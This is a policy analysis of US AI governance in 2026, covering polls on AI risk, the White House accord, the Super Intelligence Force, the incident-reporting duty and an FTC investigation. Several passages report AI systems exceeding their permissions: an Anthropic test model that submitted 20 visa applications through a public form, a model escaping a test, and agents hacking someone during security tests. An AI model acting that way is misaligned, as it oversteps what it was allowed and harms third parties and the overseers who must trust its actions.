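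In Washington, the warnings at least got some lawmakers to listen. Soares, who used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, went to meet one representative in September, and about six came through to ask how much time was left and what they should do. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents, with witnesses from groups that test frontier models. One sympathetic observer, quoted by thezvi, thought every senator there wanted both stricter liability and new legislation. The senators who attended were a small, self-selected part of the Senate. In September, Republicans blocked an attempt by senators to fast-track two AI safety bills.

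### Which frame suits which speaker

The people who made these appeals wanted overlapping things but described the danger in different ways.

| Frame | Speakers it suits | Measure it naturally supports |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Researchers, above all those who have resigned | A pause or a ban |
| National security | Conservative activists, former officials | Government tests before release |
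| Children | Parents, state attorneys general | Limits on chatbots, lawsuits |
| Jobs | Unions, populists of both parties | Taxes, retraining, limits on automation |
| Human dignity | Churches | Human decisions on weapons, hiring and care |

How people frame the dangers of AI affects which laws they ask for. On 14 October a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. They may well win better protection for teenagers, but a victory would do little about a model that escapes from a test before any customer has used it. The encyclical's emphasis on dignity does little to address that risk either.

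The Humans First letter did well to present AI as a security issue. It listed threats to banks, elections, infrastructure and the military, which a Republican president can discuss without seeming fanciful, and asked for tests that would also find the dangers Coxon worries about. But if AI is mainly a matter for the intelligence services, officials can reasonably refuse to publish the test results, and then neither voters nor outside researchers can tell whether the tests were any good.

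Critics have long complained that framing AI as an extinction risk draws attention away from harms it already causes, such as discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how much each group worried about different risks.

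Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, which remained the larger concern whichever headlines people had read. With so many participants, a strong distraction effect would almost certainly have shown up.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that ordinary readers can worry about only so much. They are weaker evidence about institutions, which do have fixed budgets and staff. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, it kept the work on loss of control and ruled out a focus on bias, a change that didn't require any minister to stop caring about discrimination. Reading a few headlines is also much weaker exposure than a year of news coverage, so the experiments can't rule out a slow change in what newspapers and legislators pay attention to.

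### Majorities without much weight

Polls consistently find that Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and three got the same figure, 64%, on different questions. In a poll of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute released with its October 2025 statement, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute had an interest in the result. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that 64% said AI was developing "too fast" in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which have no stake in AI rules. David Shor, a pollster who works for Democrats, found that 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

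The betting site Polymarket posted that nearly eight in ten poll respondents wanted to slow or stop AI, but didn't say who had conducted the poll. The figure is of little use without that information, because a sponsor's wording can change the result considerably, as the polls on SB 1047 showed.

In Shor's polling, 80% of respondents also expected AI to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years. Large majorities in both parties wanted the government to act immediately, even after the pollsters raised the risk from China, which is the administration's main argument against regulation. Shor's post did not give the question's wording or the percentages for this result.

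His most important figure was AI's rank of 22nd among 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime. Its importance had risen as much in one week around Coxon's resignation as in the year before. Even thezvi, who favours strict rules, doubted that opinions would look as strong once pollsters allowed for how rarely people think about AI.

A large majority is much less useful to a campaign when voters rank the issue low. Suppose that 640 of 1,000 voters want AI slowed and 360 do not, but only 20 of the first group and 5 of the second would change their vote over it. A candidate who supports slowing AI gains a net 15 votes, although her position has a majority of 280. She might reasonably decide that 15 votes are not worth a fight with a super PAC. If another incident raised the 20 to 100, her net gain would rise to 95 votes, even if nobody changed their opinion of AI.

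### From the shelved order to the June order

Trump postponed the order on voluntary reviews in May but signed an order on frontier AI in June. It required a framework of voluntary safety and security standards for new models. By late July, the White House had shared a draft with the leading developers and was collecting their comments, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The public had not seen the draft by the end of that month, so outsiders could not challenge its contents. Developers know the most about whether a standard is workable, but they also have the most to gain from a weak one.

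Bloomberg reported on 17 July that officials were also discussing a stronger measure, a watchdog for frontier models based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That body is private and the brokerage industry pays for it, but it works under government supervision and can fine brokers or expel them from the business. An AI version could have satisfied both people who wanted real penalties and people who dislike federal agencies. But the risk of regulatory capture would have been considerable, because a handful of developers would have funded the body that oversaw them.

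In September Trump moved away from rules of any kind, calling the warnings a "hoax" and saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two weeks later he appeared with the companies' executives to announce a safety agreement.

### What the accord binds anyone to do

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined the agreement of 29 September, which MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* calls the White House Accord on Superintelligence Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities. They accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to oversee safety. The accord is not legally binding, but Trump called it "morally binding".

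The outside auditor is the most useful part of the accord, but its value depends on who appoints the auditor, what the auditor may see and what happens when the auditor finds a problem. The Great American AI Act would have settled these questions with federally licensed auditors and daily fines. Under the accord, a company that ignored its auditor would face bad publicity.

The promises could still gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers, so a developer that advertised independent audits and then skipped them would risk a lawsuit. If a company wrote the accord's commitments into the safety plan it publishes under SB 53, California could also enforce them, at least until Congress overrode the state law.

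Trump signed an executive order on the same day telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) identifies it as Executive Order 14434. The order could make the debate over a ban harder to follow, though it changes no statute. Sanders and Casar want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning something that doesn't exist yet, but in the government's new terminology their proposal sounds like a ban on chatbots. The order also calls for a proposed federal definition of the term, and the extent of the confusion will depend largely on whether that definition covers today's models.

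### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

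Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders funded much of the campaign for lighter rules, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Michael wrote a memo that used Anthropic's behaviour against it, and the Pentagon relied on that memo to call the company a supply-chain risk. He is now building the system through which developers, including Anthropic, will have to report their accidents to the government.

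The Force is also supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The administration evidently noticed that churches had joined the debate, but consulting them does not give them a vote.

The Force acted within a week, after Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. None of the applications went through, and the model had not broken into any system. The next day the Force announced that all AI companies must report such incidents and repair the damage, and called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the move as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

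It is unclear how much power the Force has. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, noted that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Eight days after the announcement, according to MeriTalk, the Force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory. For now, the federal duty has no deadline or fines, unlike SB 53, which the industry's allies call burdensome. Companies that want government contracts still have reasons to comply.

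At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter and agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the report will cover cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability". The last topic marks a change from June 2025, when the Commerce Department left loss of control off its testing centre's task list.

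The members did not discuss new laws or rules. They have 120 days to make recommendations, so their deadline is 12 February 2027 if that period began with the charter.

The appeals were probably only part of the reason for the change. The visa forms are a better explanation for the reporting duty than any letter, since the duty came a day after Anthropic's disclosure. Trump had also talked about setting up an AI task force about a month before he did so, possibly before Amodei published his essay. The warnings, the incidents and an election five weeks away all added to the pressure for an accord that September, and no official has said which of them led to it.

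### The FTC investigation

The investigation with the most legal weight concerns consumers. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas and often come before a lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each is more than 50 pages long. The agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It plans to send demands to other AI organisations later and to make senior executives testify.

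The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC could bring a deception case if a company told customers its models were under control while its own records showed otherwise. An unfairness case would be harder, because the agency would have to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. The owner of a hacked server may never have bought anything from the developer, and a visa form that nobody processed injured few people, if any.

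Ferguson seems willing to apply the law beyond its usual subjects. He has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC has also said that it does not want to hinder American dominance in AI. A strong case would help the agency argue, as it did in July, that federal consumer law should override conflicting state AI laws. If it settles for better privacy notices, the states will have a good argument against overriding their laws.

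### Competition with China and distrust of licensing

The administration is avoiding binding rules mainly because of China. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

At the September Senate hearing, one senator gave the critics' reply that the United States and China are not really racing towards uncontrolled systems. He argued that China's rulers, who keep tight control over their society, would meet the same problems and stop any AI that got out of control. Another senator answered that China does not care about human life. Neither offered evidence about Chinese laboratories. The first argument is still more persuasive, because a government that fears losing power to its own citizens would presumably not want to lose it to AI either.

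The other reason is distrust of licensing, which Andreessen warned in 2023 would keep out start-ups. Even a voluntary review could have that effect. If banks and hospitals refused to buy models that the government had not reviewed, a start-up waiting eight months for a review could not sell to them in the meantime.

That argument is a reason to give small developers exemptions and reviewers short deadlines. It is also in tension with the administration's own export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which lasted until about the end of June 2026. Export controls usually work through licences, so officials were deciding where a company could offer its best products. They seem to object less to licensing than to a system with published criteria, which would also limit their own discretion.

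Some in Trump's party did not share this reluctance. Republican-led Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, which went further than Humans First had asked.

### Where the measures stand in December 2026

| Measure | Latest public step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Standards under the June order | Draft with the developers in July | Voluntary |
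| White House accord | Signed 29 September | None |
| Duty to report incidents | Announced 9 October | Described as mandatory, with no stated penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force | First meeting 15 October, recommendations due in February 2027 | Advises the president |
| FTC investigation | Demands sent 14 October | A court can enforce the demands |
| Justice Department task force | Announced 5 November | Coordinates cases under existing laws |

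The Justice Department's task force will be the Force's contact for prosecutions. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will also take over the work of the department's existing task force against state AI laws. According to its memo, the new task force will pursue fraud and foreign misuse, and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The same lawyers may therefore help prosecute a company's misconduct and challenge the state law that would have required the company to disclose it.

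Congress may add duties backed by penalties once Democrats take control in January. In November, members of both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. It has more than two dozen members and plans to examine incidents as they happen and help write bills. Its founders have not yet had to agree on a bill. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, had left open the possibility of a select committee on AI, but that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

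Until Congress acts, compliance with the reporting duty depends on companies' willingness to admit what their models have done. Anthropic did so in October, and the government called its use of federal systems "fraudulent". The next developer to find strange forms in its logs will consider that reaction when deciding how quickly to report them.
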